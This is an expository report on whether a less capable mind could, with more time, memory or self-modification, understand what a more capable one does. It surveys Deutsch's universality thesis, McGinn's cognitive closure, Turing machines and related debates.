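# Can a less capable mind understand what a more capable mind understands, given more time or memory?

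## What the question asks

People disagree about why some minds understand things that others do not. Some think a less capable mind is only slower or short of memory, so with enough time and memory it could understand whatever a more capable mind understands. Others think there are things it could never understand, however long it tried. The disagreement appears in the philosophy of mind, the theory of computation and the study of human and animal intelligence, and in recent decades writers have applied it to machines that might one day think far better than people do.

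Suppose a dog, a ten-year-old and a physicist are each shown a page from a quantum theory textbook. The page works out that an electron in a very narrow box can have a certain lowest energy, or 4, 9 or 16 times that energy, but nothing in between. If the physicist hasn't met the derivation before, she lacks only time, and twenty minutes would be enough. The child might understand the page after ten years of mathematics lessons, but the child's brain would also mature over those years, so the adult who finally read it would have had more than extra time. The dog seems to lack something else. Nobody expects that it would understand the page if it lived longer, though it is surprisingly hard to say exactly what is missing.

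The dispute is over whether a person facing a far more capable mind would be in the physicist's position or the dog's.

### Four meanings of "understand"

A reader can get several things from that page. She can follow it, confirming that each line comes from the one before by a rule she knows. She can check the result by putting the final formula back into the equation at the top and seeing that both sides agree, even if she has no idea how anybody found the formula. She can also use the result. A child who learns that the lowest energy is 2 units, and that the third level is 9 times the lowest, will correctly say that the third level is 18 units.

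Or she can grasp why it holds. In quantum theory an electron behaves like a wave, and a whole number of half-waves has to fit between the two walls, as on a guitar string with fixed ends. Doubling the number of half-waves halves the wavelength, which doubles the momentum. The energy grows with the square of the momentum, so the energies rise as 1, 4, 9, 16. A reader who sees this can predict that the steps will disappear if the walls are removed. She will also object if she reads on the next page that a wider box raises the energies, since a wider box leaves room for longer waves, which have less energy.

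Philosophers of understanding have mostly focused on this grasp of reasons. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Stephen Grimm asks what a person gains by understanding why an eclipse occurred, beyond knowing that it did. He describes a view, with roots going back at least to Aristotle, that the person gains knowledge of the cause. Knowing the cause may not be enough for understanding, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) recounts Duncan Pritchard's case of someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how it produces the effect. Other philosophers in the entry look for the difference between knowing and understanding in what a person can do. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one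 and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills calls this sort of ability "cognitive control".

Some philosophers doubt that these abilities set understanding apart from knowledge. Kareem Khalifa thinks ordinary scientific knowledge already involves them, and Emily Sullivan makes a similar point about knowing the colour of a traffic light. The disagreement matters less here because both grant that understanding involves abilities of some kind. This report therefore uses "understanding" to mean grasping why something is so. A mind shows this grasp by explaining the thing, applying it to new cases and noticing errors in it.

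Those tests are necessary because a mind's own report that it understands something is weak evidence that it does. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong about it.

Another issue is whether one mind can pass its understanding to another. Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer in the way that knowledge does. For example, a teacher can tell a class how diabetes works, and the class may still not understand it. Grimm answers with an everyday case. If you ask why I am late and I reply "traffic", you understand at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hearer first needs the right "conceptual scaffolding". You already had yours from years of experience with roads and cars. Much of the dispute about weaker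 and stronger minds is about whether there is scaffolding that a given mind could never build, however patiently it worked or was taught.

### In principle and in practice

A person may be able to do something in principle that they could never do in practice. Logicians use truth tables to test whether a compound statement is true in every possible case. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the component statements, with the result for each. Three components need 8 rows, and each further component doubles the number. At one row per second, without stopping, a statement with 31 components takes 68 years. One with 60 takes more than 36 billion years, well over twice the age of the universe, although the method is no harder to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) uses the same example. It says that a person working by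 rote could in principle test any such statement, given enough time, tenacity, paper and pencils, but in practice can manage only a few components.

Memory is limited, as well as time. Liesbeth De Mol, a historian and philosopher of computing, points out in *Turing Machines* (2018) that some well-defined calculations may need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe.

When someone claims that a person "could" understand something given enough time, it helps to ask how much time that would take. The claim may be true only in principle, as it is for the 60-component table. That would still interest a philosopher who wants to know whether any truths lie permanently beyond us, but not an engineer who has to approve a design by Friday. Unlike limits in principle, practical limits also change. An ordinary laptop, for example, gets through the 31-component table quickly.

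### More time, more memory, or a changed mind

Giving a less capable mind more time is simpler than giving it more memory, because "memory" can mean two things. Working memory is the small amount of information that a mind can hold and manipulate at once. External memory is storage outside the mind, such as paper or a computer, which the mind has to read piece by piece.

Multiplying 47 by 86 shows the difference between having more working memory and needing less of it. To do it in your head, you must remember 3,760 (47 times 80) while you work out 282 (47 times 6), then add the two. Most people find this uncomfortable. Writing the partial results on paper makes it easy because you need less working memory, although its capacity hasn't changed.

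The dispute depends partly on whether a big enough notebook can always make up for limited working memory. Harald Striepe, commenting on *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), a blog post that excerpts a conversation with the Australian novelist, objects that grasping complex relationships requires some simultaneous modelling, and so enough working memory to do it in. If he is right, someone might record every part of an idea in a notebook and still never be able to see how the parts fit together.

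The remaining remedy is self-modification, in which an agent changes its own hardware, program or ways of thinking, as a person would by getting an implant that doubled her working memory. It helps to distinguish the bare mind, the mind with tools and the altered mind, because what is true of one may be false of another. For example, a person will never finish the 31-component table without paper but will finish it in a morning with a laptop. The boundaries are blurred, since a child who learns algebra also changes her ways of thinking, and most people would call that learning rather than self-modification. An alteration could also go so deep that one might doubt whether the original mind had come to understand anything or a different mind had replaced it.

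### Turing machines, simulation and the Church-Turing thesis

People on several sides of this dispute draw their arguments from the theory of computation, especially from a machine that the mathematician Alan Turing described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing began with a person calculating on paper. Because human memory is, he wrote, "necessarily limited", he imagined a machine with only a finite number of internal conditions, or states. The machine also has a tape, which he called the analogue of paper, divided into squares that can each hold one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine what it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Loosely speaking, the states correspond to what the person holds in mind, and the tape is external memory.

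De Mol gives a machine that adds two numbers. It represents each number by a row of 1s, with one extra 1 so that zero also leaves a mark. To add 3 and 4, the tape starts with four 1s, then a 0, then five 1s, and the machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1. These are all its rules:

| State | If the square holds 1 | If the square holds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 0, move right, go to B | (does not arise) |
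| B | leave it, move right, stay in B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| C | leave it, move left, stay in C | leave it, move right, go to D |
| D | write 0, move right, stop | (does not arise) |

In state A the machine erases the first 1. In state B it moves right to the 0 between the two rows and changes it to a 1, which joins them into one row of nine. In state C it moves back to the left end, and in state D it erases one more 1. After ten steps, eight 1s remain, which represent 7 under the convention about the extra 1. A person could follow this table without a mistake and not notice that it does addition.

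One machine simulates another when it works out, step by step, what the other would do. Turing showed that a single machine, which he called universal, could do this for every machine of his kind. The other machine's rules are written on the universal machine's tape as a string of symbols. Further along the tape, the universal machine keeps a record of the other machine's state, position and tape contents. It repeatedly reads the latest entry in the record, finds the rule that applies, and writes the entry that the rule leads to. Given the rules of the adding machine, it would also arrive at 7. It would need far more than ten steps, because simulating each of the ten involves a search and a good deal of copying. Its own set of rules stays the same whichever machine it simulates. Simulating a more complex machine may take more tape and time, but the theory assumes as much of both as the job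 requires.

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by following an effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that gives the result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim in the 1930s, starting from definitions that looked quite different. The thesis is not a theorem in the ordinary sense. Turing described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

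The thesis covers only what human beings can calculate by rote, which is less than its reputation suggests. It leaves open whether a brain is itself a kind of Turing machine, since showing that would require a further claim about physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer of a suitable kind could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, but he had a quantum computer in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether an ordinary Turing machine could simulate every such system to any desired accuracy is still an open question. The thesis also guarantees only that a patient person with enough paper can follow any program to the end, not that the person will understand why it works. Turing himself described the work of human clerks whom a computer could replace as done "without understanding".

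Computability theory sets absolute limits on what computers can do. For example, no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. But if all minds are Turing machines, they all share this limit, so it cannot explain the difference between a weaker mind and a stronger one.

### The four positions

Deutsch and Egan are the main defenders of the universality thesis, which holds that any mind able to form explanations can in principle understand whatever any other mind can. In Egan's version, this takes patience and "a very large notebook". The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that some truths are closed to us, because a kind of mind may be unable, by its constitution, to form the concepts a truth requires. He calls this cognitive closure. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge holds that a mind could be superior to ours in kind, so that running a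 weaker mind faster would not close the gap. The last position is that a weaker mind can change itself to reach parity, the state in which it understands everything the stronger one can. This position draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that what a mind can eventually reach includes whatever it could reach by first creating a better mind. Some of these positions are compatible. Egan could be wrong about what a person with a notebook can understand, for example, and parity might still be possible through a new or altered mind.

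## The view that any mind able to explain can explain everything

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch defends the universality thesis partly as an answer to him. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch points out that "capacity" could mean speed and memory, which computers can add to, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. It could also mean some ability that no amount of machinery would give us, but Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, and he puts it on a level with belief in the supernatural.

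Deutsch calls the minds that the thesis covers "people". He told the magazine Nautilus that the term includes any beings on other planets who can create new explanations. He doesn't count chimpanzees or dogs.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out the first four premises below in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The fifth comes from his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019).

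1. A human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. The only limits that a brain's hardware sets are therefore limits of speed and memory.
3. Technology can raise both to the level of any other being's. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
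4. If another being has a specialised part that gives it some concept, that part is itself a computer, and we could add one like it to a human brain.
5. All minds that create explanations do it in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses.

Therefore, no concept that another mind can grasp is out of our reach.

The first premise, that a brain can run any program, is easy to confuse with its converse, that a computer could simulate a brain. Deutsch's 1985 proposal was about simulation. He told the investor Naval Ravikant, in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), that he had proved this idea, which he calls the "Turing conjecture", provided that quantum theory is true. But he also told Patel that quantum theory is false and that another theory will follow it. Turing's clerk is better evidence for the premise, since a person with enough paper can follow the rules of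 any Turing machine.

Speed and memory still matter if the second and third premises are true. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and says that we couldn't solve some versions of it in the age of the universe. He claims only that we could have whatever speed and memory another being has.

An online critique, *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), objects that no physical system is truly universal, because real computers have finite memory. Deutsch answers this objection in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. He said that the computer he was speaking on also had finite memory, but behaved exactly as a universal machine would because the call didn't come near its limits. That is a fair answer for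 a video call, but a brain trying to follow an alien's physics might be well past its limits, which is one way of reading Rees's worry.

Another objection in the critique is that a radically augmented human would be a different kind of intelligence, so her success would tell us nothing about ordinary humans. This seems too strong for small additions, since nobody thinks a spreadsheet gives an accountant a different kind of mind. The objection has some force for large additions, and it means that Deutsch's conclusion is about people together with whatever they would have to add to themselves.

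Deutsch illustrates the fourth premise with someone born without the part of the brain needed for love, or for mathematical insight. That part works by sending electrical signals to other neurons and changing the concentrations of chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and Deutsch says the person would then be able to feel love. This is a good reply to the idea that aliens might understand more because their brains contain something ours lack. But someone has to know what the device should compute. People who lacked a concept might be unable to design the part that would give it to them, and might need to get that part from the aliens.

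The fifth premise is about software. Deutsch contrasts the way people find new ideas with evolution, which can improve a wing only through small changes, each of which must leave the animal able to survive. An aircraft designer can consider making wings out of paper and reject the idea without building anything. She can also jump to a design that could not be reached through a series of working aeroplanes. When Ravikant asked whether this ability was a consequence of being universal, Deutsch agreed that this is what "universal" means here, saying, "We can get to any idea."

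### Egan's notebook and Aaronson's slow motion

Egan takes a similar view in *Interview with Greg Egan*. He says that he could program his 1988 Amiga 500 to do anything his 2008 iMac could do, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that broadly the same is true of minds, and that any species that has mastered abstract reasoning has the same general-purpose tools as any other reasoner. Billion-year-old aliens would know plenty that we don't, but he believes that we could understand it if they told us.

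The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a related conclusion in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post mostly about why he doubts that superhuman AI is near. He is willing to believe that such machines are possible, but has trouble believing that they would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs.

Aaronson's reason comes from comparing Turing machines with finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. A finite automaton can't check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by an equally long row of closing ones for rows of every length, because long enough rows need more states to count than it has. A Turing machine can do it by crossing brackets off in pairs. Aaronson says that computational power has a ceiling, so no further machine is as far beyond the Turing machine as the Turing machine is beyond the automaton. Above a certain threshold,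 every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in how fast they do it.

He then imagines a human who thinks ten thousand times faster than we do. He says we could follow such a person's history only by "playing it in extreme slow motion". An hour of that person's thinking would take us nearly fourteen months to go through, and a year would take ten thousand years.

Deutsch, Egan and Aaronson would give the weaker mind different kinds of help. Egan gives it a notebook but doesn't change the brain, so his claim fails if some ideas have to be held in working memory all at once. Deutsch could accept that such ideas exist and reply that we should enlarge working memory. Aaronson's ceiling is a limit on what machines can compute. To draw a conclusion about comprehension, he has to assume that a person who replays a better mind's thoughts slowly enough will understand them, which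 is disputed. Egan also sounds less certain than Deutsch. He says "I suspect" and "I believe", whereas Deutsch says Rees's suggestion "cannot be so".

### Adults who cannot read a form

If every person can explain whatever any other person can, some large differences between people need an explanation. Patel told Deutsch that 21 to 24 percent of Americans fell into the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey. He said this meant they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, and whether the theory fails if they can't.

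Deutsch granted that brain damage can leave someone without the necessary hardware. But he said of the people in the survey that "if it's 24% of the population, then it's definitely not hardware." He thinks the cause is software, meaning the ideas and habits a mind has acquired, plus any inborn ones that later learning can change. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, who had to migrate to a very alien place, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear would have more to learn than a language, since quantum computing belongs to a culture that values logic. When Patel pressed him on whether such people could come to understand it, Deutsch said yes.

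These examples show that failing to learn something is poor evidence of being unable to learn it, but they don't show that everybody could learn it. We know that people like Hall can learn Mandarin because many have. But nobody has taken a large group of adults who struggle with a deposit slip, given them the motivation and years of teaching that Deutsch has in mind, and found that all of them could explain quantum computing. A common problem can still be physical. Short-sightedness is at least as common in many countries, and it usually comes from the shape of the eye.

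Patel next cited identical twins who grew up in different families. He said that their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and that this is as close as one person's scores on two different days. He thought separated twins should differ more than that if culture explained the differences between people. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond, without realising it, to some feature that twins share. Patel objected that this requires a trait that parents reliably react to but researchers have failed to find.

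Walker asked whether the heritability of traits such as IQ limits the idea of universal explainers. Deutsch replied, "It would if it was true." Pinker answered that the evidence doesn't come only from separated twins. Researchers also compare identical twins with fraternal ones, and adopted siblings with biological ones, and they look for statistical links between people's genomes and their traits. He agreed that genes may act indirectly, for instance by leading a clever child to spend more time in libraries. He also agreed that heritability describes differences across a group and doesn't explain how a particular person came up with a particular idea.

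Pinker's argument is stronger here. Deutsch might be right about any single study, but he could attribute any correlation to an unknown influence. He rejects claims that some problem is insoluble partly because one could say the same about anything, and his reply about twins has the same fault.

Deutsch's universality thesis allows people to differ in speed and memory, and these differences could be heritable. If the twin studies show that some people inherit brains that learn more slowly or hold less at once, Deutsch can say that more time and better technology would close the gap. The twin evidence counts mainly against his further claim that the differences between healthy people come from software. It is a bigger problem for Egan, who offers no way to improve the brain itself. Experiments would have to determine how much those differences affect what people can learn.

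### A human mind in an ape's brain

In the same interview Deutsch said it would be possible to program an ape with a fully human intellect. Transferring the program from a human mind would take "intricate changes at the neuron level", he said, but not surgery to repair a defect. An ape has far less memory than a person and lacks some of our specialised parts. Deutsch guesses that this wouldn't matter much, because people don't use all of their memory or specialised parts either. While he was talking to Patel, for example, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano or drive a car. He thinks the experiment would be highly immoral, because it would create a person in deficient hardware.

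The piano example doesn't show that an ape has enough memory to explain things. Even if an ape could free a lot of memory, nobody knows how much a mind needs to do this. Deutsch's 2019 essay gives some indirect support for the view that an ape has enough. He argues that our ancestors were already copying one another's complex skills with understanding before modern humans appeared, and that the resulting culture drove the evolution of larger memories. If so, minds with less memory than ours could already explain things, though the extra memory was apparently useful.

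It is odd to call rewiring neurons "programming", because a laptop can run a new program without changes to its circuits, while a brain stores what it has learned largely in the connections between its neurons. Changing a brain's program therefore partly means changing the machine. If "software" includes any rearrangement of an ape's neurons that would make the ape think like a person, it includes nearly every way an ape's brain could differ from ours, and the claim that our differences from apes are mostly software becomes much less informative.

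The ape also shows that universal hardware isn't enough by itself. A commenter on the Egan interview, wsinda, objected that earthworms have neurons and sensors too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. Deutsch and Egan can both answer that worms lack the right program. But suppose an ape's brain could run the human program, as Deutsch believes. An ordinary ape still wouldn't understand quantum theory even if it lived for a million years, because nobody has installed the program and the ape can't write it. Rees could therefore accept everything Deutsch says about hardware and still ask whether some further program could surpass ours as ours surpasses the ape's.

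### What is proved and what is guessed

Deutsch answers that no such further program exists. He writes that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a blog post that quotes this line, wrongly says that it "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis".

Anyone can check Turing's construction of a universal machine, but that machine can do what others do only because someone writes their rules on its tape. Deutsch told Pinker that a universal machine "can be programmed" to speak any language but doesn't come with the knowledge built in, and that creating that knowledge is the real problem. A mind learning a new subject has to create its own explanations, or at least recreate them from what a teacher says. Computational universality means that some program would do this, but not that we are running that program, or that every program able to explain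 a few things can explain everything.

Programs on the same hardware can differ greatly in ability. Another commenter on the Egan interview, who signs as D, compares two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, and puts Rybka about 400 rating points ahead. Under the usual formula, Rybka would be expected to score about ten points in every eleven games. Extra time might help the weaker chess program catch up, but a program that only adds numbers will never play chess however long it runs, even on a computer that could run a chess program.

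Deutsch doesn't think that explaining comes in degrees like this. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he describes "jumps to universality", including one in number systems. Some ways of writing numbers run out of symbols as the numbers get bigger, but ten digits and the rule that a digit's place determines its value are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks that human thought made a similar jump. The number example shows that a small change can remove a limit altogether, but also that a system is universal only over some range of things. The same digits and rule can't express a half until someone adds something new, such as a decimal point. Nobody has said exactly what the range is for explanations, so nobody can check that the human mind covers it.

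Deutsch is more cautious about this than some of his followers. He says in the book that there could conceivably be other levels between AI and a universal explainer, but he knows of no plausible argument that there are, so he "tentatively" assumes that there aren't. In 2024 he told Ravikant that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that thinks as people do, without a theory of what it is. In an earlier essay, *Creative blocks*, he says that what sets human brains apart can't be specified in the way that other features of programs can. Nobody has written down the human program, so nobody can at present prove that it can reach every explanation.

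When Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble, Deutsch admitted that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. But he defends the conjecture by arguing that anyone who says we can't understand something owes an explanation of why. Mathematicians have met this standard by proving that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer them. He thinks even this wouldn't put physics beyond us. If a law of nature contained an undecidable function, we couldn't work out the function's values and so couldn't make certain predictions, but we could still write the function into the law and study its properties.

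This is a reasonable demand of someone who says that a particular problem is beyond us, but less reasonable of Rees, who says only that something might be. Deutsch also replies that a truth we could never understand would make the world inexplicable, but this assumes what he is trying to show. If aliens understood a theory that we never could, the world would be explicable to them. Deutsch's conclusion follows only if we can explain whatever anyone else can, which is the universality thesis.

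One of Deutsch's own examples shows how hard it would be to tell whether our minds have a limit. To argue that a creative mind mustn't have limits on what it can think about, he told Pinker about an imaginary machine, built in 1900 to find new sources of electricity but unable to think about uranium. He said it would never have invented nuclear power and would eventually have stopped making progress. But the machine might have made progress for decades first, with steam, batteries and sunlight, without knowing that anything was missing. Human science has a far longer and broader record of success, which is good evidence that we can understand a very wide range of things, but that record can't rule out a limit we haven't reached yet.

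### Deutsch on current AI

Deutsch thinks a mind either can explain or can't, so he gives little weight to programs' steady improvement at human tasks. He wrote in 2011 that becoming better at pretending to think is not the same as coming closer to thinking. He still held this view in December 2025, when he said in The Spectator's *David Deutsch* (2025) that the AI community was "nowhere near" achieving general intelligence and that large language models were "not the way to achieve it". He compared people who see human-like thought in these systems to people who see it in their pets.

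David Deutsch has accepted one description of what would change his mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The choice of problem matters to him because he thinks human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing what to care about.

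Albergotti reported in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, in which a model would try to rediscover relativity using only the evidence available to Einstein. Albergotti's answer in June 2026 to whether a model could do this was "Probably not." He wrote that an "algorithmic piece" was missing and that training on images and sound might help to supply it. This makes the gap sound more like an engineering problem than it does in Deutsch's account.

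If a successor to today's language models passed Altman's test, Deutsch would have been wrong about how to build a program that creates explanations. Researchers could then run smaller and larger versions of that program to see whether the smaller ones only took longer or never reached some explanations at all.

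## The view that some truths are closed to the human mind

Rees said only that some truths might be beyond us, but the philosopher Colin McGinn has named one. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argued that some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious, and that human beings can never understand what it is. The explanation might be simple, but McGinn thinks we have the wrong kind of mind for it, so neither more time nor a much larger brain that formed its ideas in the same way would help. Several other thinkers have argued for similar limits, and their critics call them the "new mysterians".

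### What "closed" means

On McGinn's definition, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot give it a grasp of that property or theory. The definition applies to types of mind, so a person who never studied chemistry isn't closed to it, because other humans can learn it. It also concerns a mind's ways of getting new concepts, not the concepts it already has. Nobody in 1700 had the concept of an electron, but people had ways of arriving at it, which monkeys presumably lack. Electrons exist even if monkeys can't conceive of them, so a truth closed to us could still be an ordinary part of nature.

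The limit also has to come from the mind. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), illustrate this with the edge of the visible universe. No one, however intelligent, can observe what lies past it, so our ignorance of what is there isn't closure.

To show how closure would work, McGinn imagines a mind of the kind the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought we all have, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could carefully measure how the pressure of a gas in a sealed jar rises with its temperature. But it has never perceived a molecule, so McGinn says it can't form the idea of one. It would never learn that the pressure rises because the molecules of a hotter gas hit the walls harder and more often. It might sense that something needed explaining and stay puzzled permanently, since more time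 would only give it more measurements.

McGinn distinguishes between problems that no possible mind could solve and problems that some kinds of mind can solve and others cannot, as humans can do elementary arithmetic and armadillos cannot. He leaves open which kind the problem of consciousness is. Only the second kind could include problems that a stronger mind can solve and a weaker one cannot.

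### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn takes for granted that consciousness has some natural explanation, just as the origin of life from lifeless matter must have one. He calls the property that explains consciousness P. There seem to be two places to look for it.

One is consciousness itself. You can tell by introspection, which means attending to your own experience, that you have a headache and whether it throbs. But you only learn more about the headache by attending more carefully, not how your brain produces it.

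The other is the brain. Someone who looks into a living brain can see its colour, shape and texture, but not the headache. McGinn asks his readers to imagine a visible feature of a brain that would make it clear why the brain is conscious, and he doubts they can. He thinks this is because our senses present things laid out in space, while consciousness doesn't seem to consist of smaller things in space. The liquidity of water is easier to explain because water and its molecules are both in space, so we can picture how molecules sliding past one another make a liquid.

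Scientists often explain what they see by something they can't see, so McGinn also has to show that we couldn't infer P from our observations of the brain. He gives two reasons. First, McGinn says we form ideas of unseen things by extending what we have seen, as when we think of a molecule as a very small object. Extending what we see in a brain would only give us ideas of more things of the same sort. Second, even if we could form ideas more freely, we would have reason to accept only those that helped to explain our observations. Our observations of the brain are all physical, and McGinn holds that everything physical has a purely physical explanation, so they would never require us to bring in consciousness or the property that explains it.

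In *Mysteries and Scandals*, the philosopher Diana Pérez (2005) objects that physicists have many concepts, such as energy and spin, that they didn't form by spatial analogy. Physicists did at first picture the electron as a tiny rotating ball, but they kept the concept of spin after they had to give up that picture.

McGinn's other reason also has a gap, because he considers introspection and the study of brains separately, while a researcher can use both together. She can scan people's brains while they report what they feel, and look for something that explains why the scans and the reports vary together. Consciousness is then part of what she has to explain. McGinn might reply that she would only collect more correlations, but he can't argue that people are unable to connect facts that reach them through two different faculties, because he rejects that idea in the same paper.

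McGinn also concedes that our mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. He suggests that a mind that thought about brains in this purely abstract way might find the problem easy, though he thinks such a mind would be very different from ours. But we already think about numbers this way, and he doesn't show that we could never do the same with whatever links brains to experience. The long history of failed attempts doesn't show this either. McGinn calls it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and Pérez points out that science has answered other questions that once belonged to philosophy, such as what matter consists of.

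Even if the argument fails for consciousness, McGinn has a simpler example of a limit that has nothing to do with speed or memory. He says a person blind from birth cannot form the concept of what red looks like, although the concept is not complicated. He takes this to refute the idea that a rational mind can extend itself to every concept. Deutsch could agree about the blind person and reply, as he did about love, that a suitable device would supply what was missing. But that device would change the mind, not just give it more time or memory. It is also unclear how much we can learn about explanations from the example, because knowing what red looks like isn't the same as knowing why something is so. A blind physicist can understand why a red filter blocks green light.

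### Fodor and Chomsky on built-in structure

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind has some built-in structure, which restricts what it can represent. He concluded that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He called this epistemic boundedness, and thought the idea of an unbounded mind was incoherent.

Turing's universal machine is a problem for this argument, because it has a fixed structure yet can carry out a very wide range of computations. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) suggests that other animals may be limited like an adding machine, while human thought can be extended indefinitely, like a universal computer. Fodor could reply that even a universal computer has limits, but every other computer shares them. He may therefore be right that every mind has limits, but wrong if he concludes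 that those limits differ between kinds of mind.

A child learning to speak hears a limited sample of sentences, and countless possible grammars would fit it. The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children can learn a human language because the mind's language faculty has definite properties, and that the same properties make other possible languages unlearnable. He thinks science also depends on a faculty of this kind. He calls a question a "problem" if our minds are equipped to answer it, even if nobody has yet, and a "mystery" if they aren't.

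A learner needs some built-in preferences. The numbers 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the one before, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two each time. Many other rules also fit, and someone who took them all equally seriously could never make a prediction. But a learner who prefers one rule may still be able to consider another. Most people think of 16 first and easily understand 14 once somebody explains it. To argue from preferences to mysteries, Chomsky needs to show that there are theories we could never reach or follow, even after the ones we prefer have failed. His unlearnable languages don't quite show this, because a linguist might work out with pencil and paper the rules of a language that no child could pick up.

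### From rats to people

Chomsky says that anyone who accepts modern biology should regard it as a "truism" that human cognition has limits. We are animals, and other animals clearly have limits. A rat will never understand prime numbers and a dog will never understand electrons. Human minds came from the same evolutionary process, so it would be surprising if they were the first that could understand everything.

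Evolution also gives a reason to expect limits. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection doesn't favour mental abilities that don't help an animal survive and reproduce. McGinn writes in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, a later blog post, that our genes won't "buy a Rolls-Royce if a VW will do". He admits in a footnote that we know many things we don't need for survival, as by-products of abilities we do need, which is a large exception. Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago and report that its people evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and so will never understand curved space-time or quantum theory. This plausible prediction would have been wrong. Arguments from evolution make it likely that we have some limits, but they don't reliably show where those limits are.

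The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the comparison with animals fails because a rat can neither ask nor answer a question about prime numbers, whereas we can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Nobody has found an animal that can understand a question but not its answer. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett also argues that if we can understand the question, we should be able to understand the answer. He borrows the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best explanation of consciousness that anyone could give in under 500 pages of short English sentences. Dennett asks why we couldn't understand that book if we can understand every sentence in it.

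Dennett's argument has two problems. A reader might follow every sentence without understanding the book. Even the best book might also be inadequate, as the best account of quantum theory in a two-year-old's vocabulary presumably would be. Dennett could answer that English lets authors define new words, but this helps only if readers can build every concept they need from the ones they already have, which McGinn denies.

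The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that understanding a question is "necessarily coupled with understanding its possible answers", so if we can formulate a problem, we can also formulate its solution. This is plausible for a question such as "Is it raining?", since anyone who understands it knows what yes and no would mean. It is less plausible for "how" and "why" questions. A four-year-old can ask why the sky is blue without being able to understand an answer about the scattering of light. Kriegel could say that the child doesn't fully understand the question. But then we may not fully understand our own question about consciousness either, and being able to ask it wouldn't show that we could understand the answer.

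Erhan Demircioglu defends the comparison with animals in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016). He distinguishes linguistic closure, in which a mind can't grasp a property because it can't understand questions about it, from non-linguistic closure, in which the ability to understand questions is irrelevant. Dennett's objection affects only the linguistic kind. Dennett himself says that a chimpanzee may readily grasp something inaccessible to a dog, which suggests what non-linguistic closure might look like. Neither animal can put a question into words, so if he is right, the dog's failure must have a cause other than its lack of language. Having language wouldn't necessarily protect us from a similar limit.

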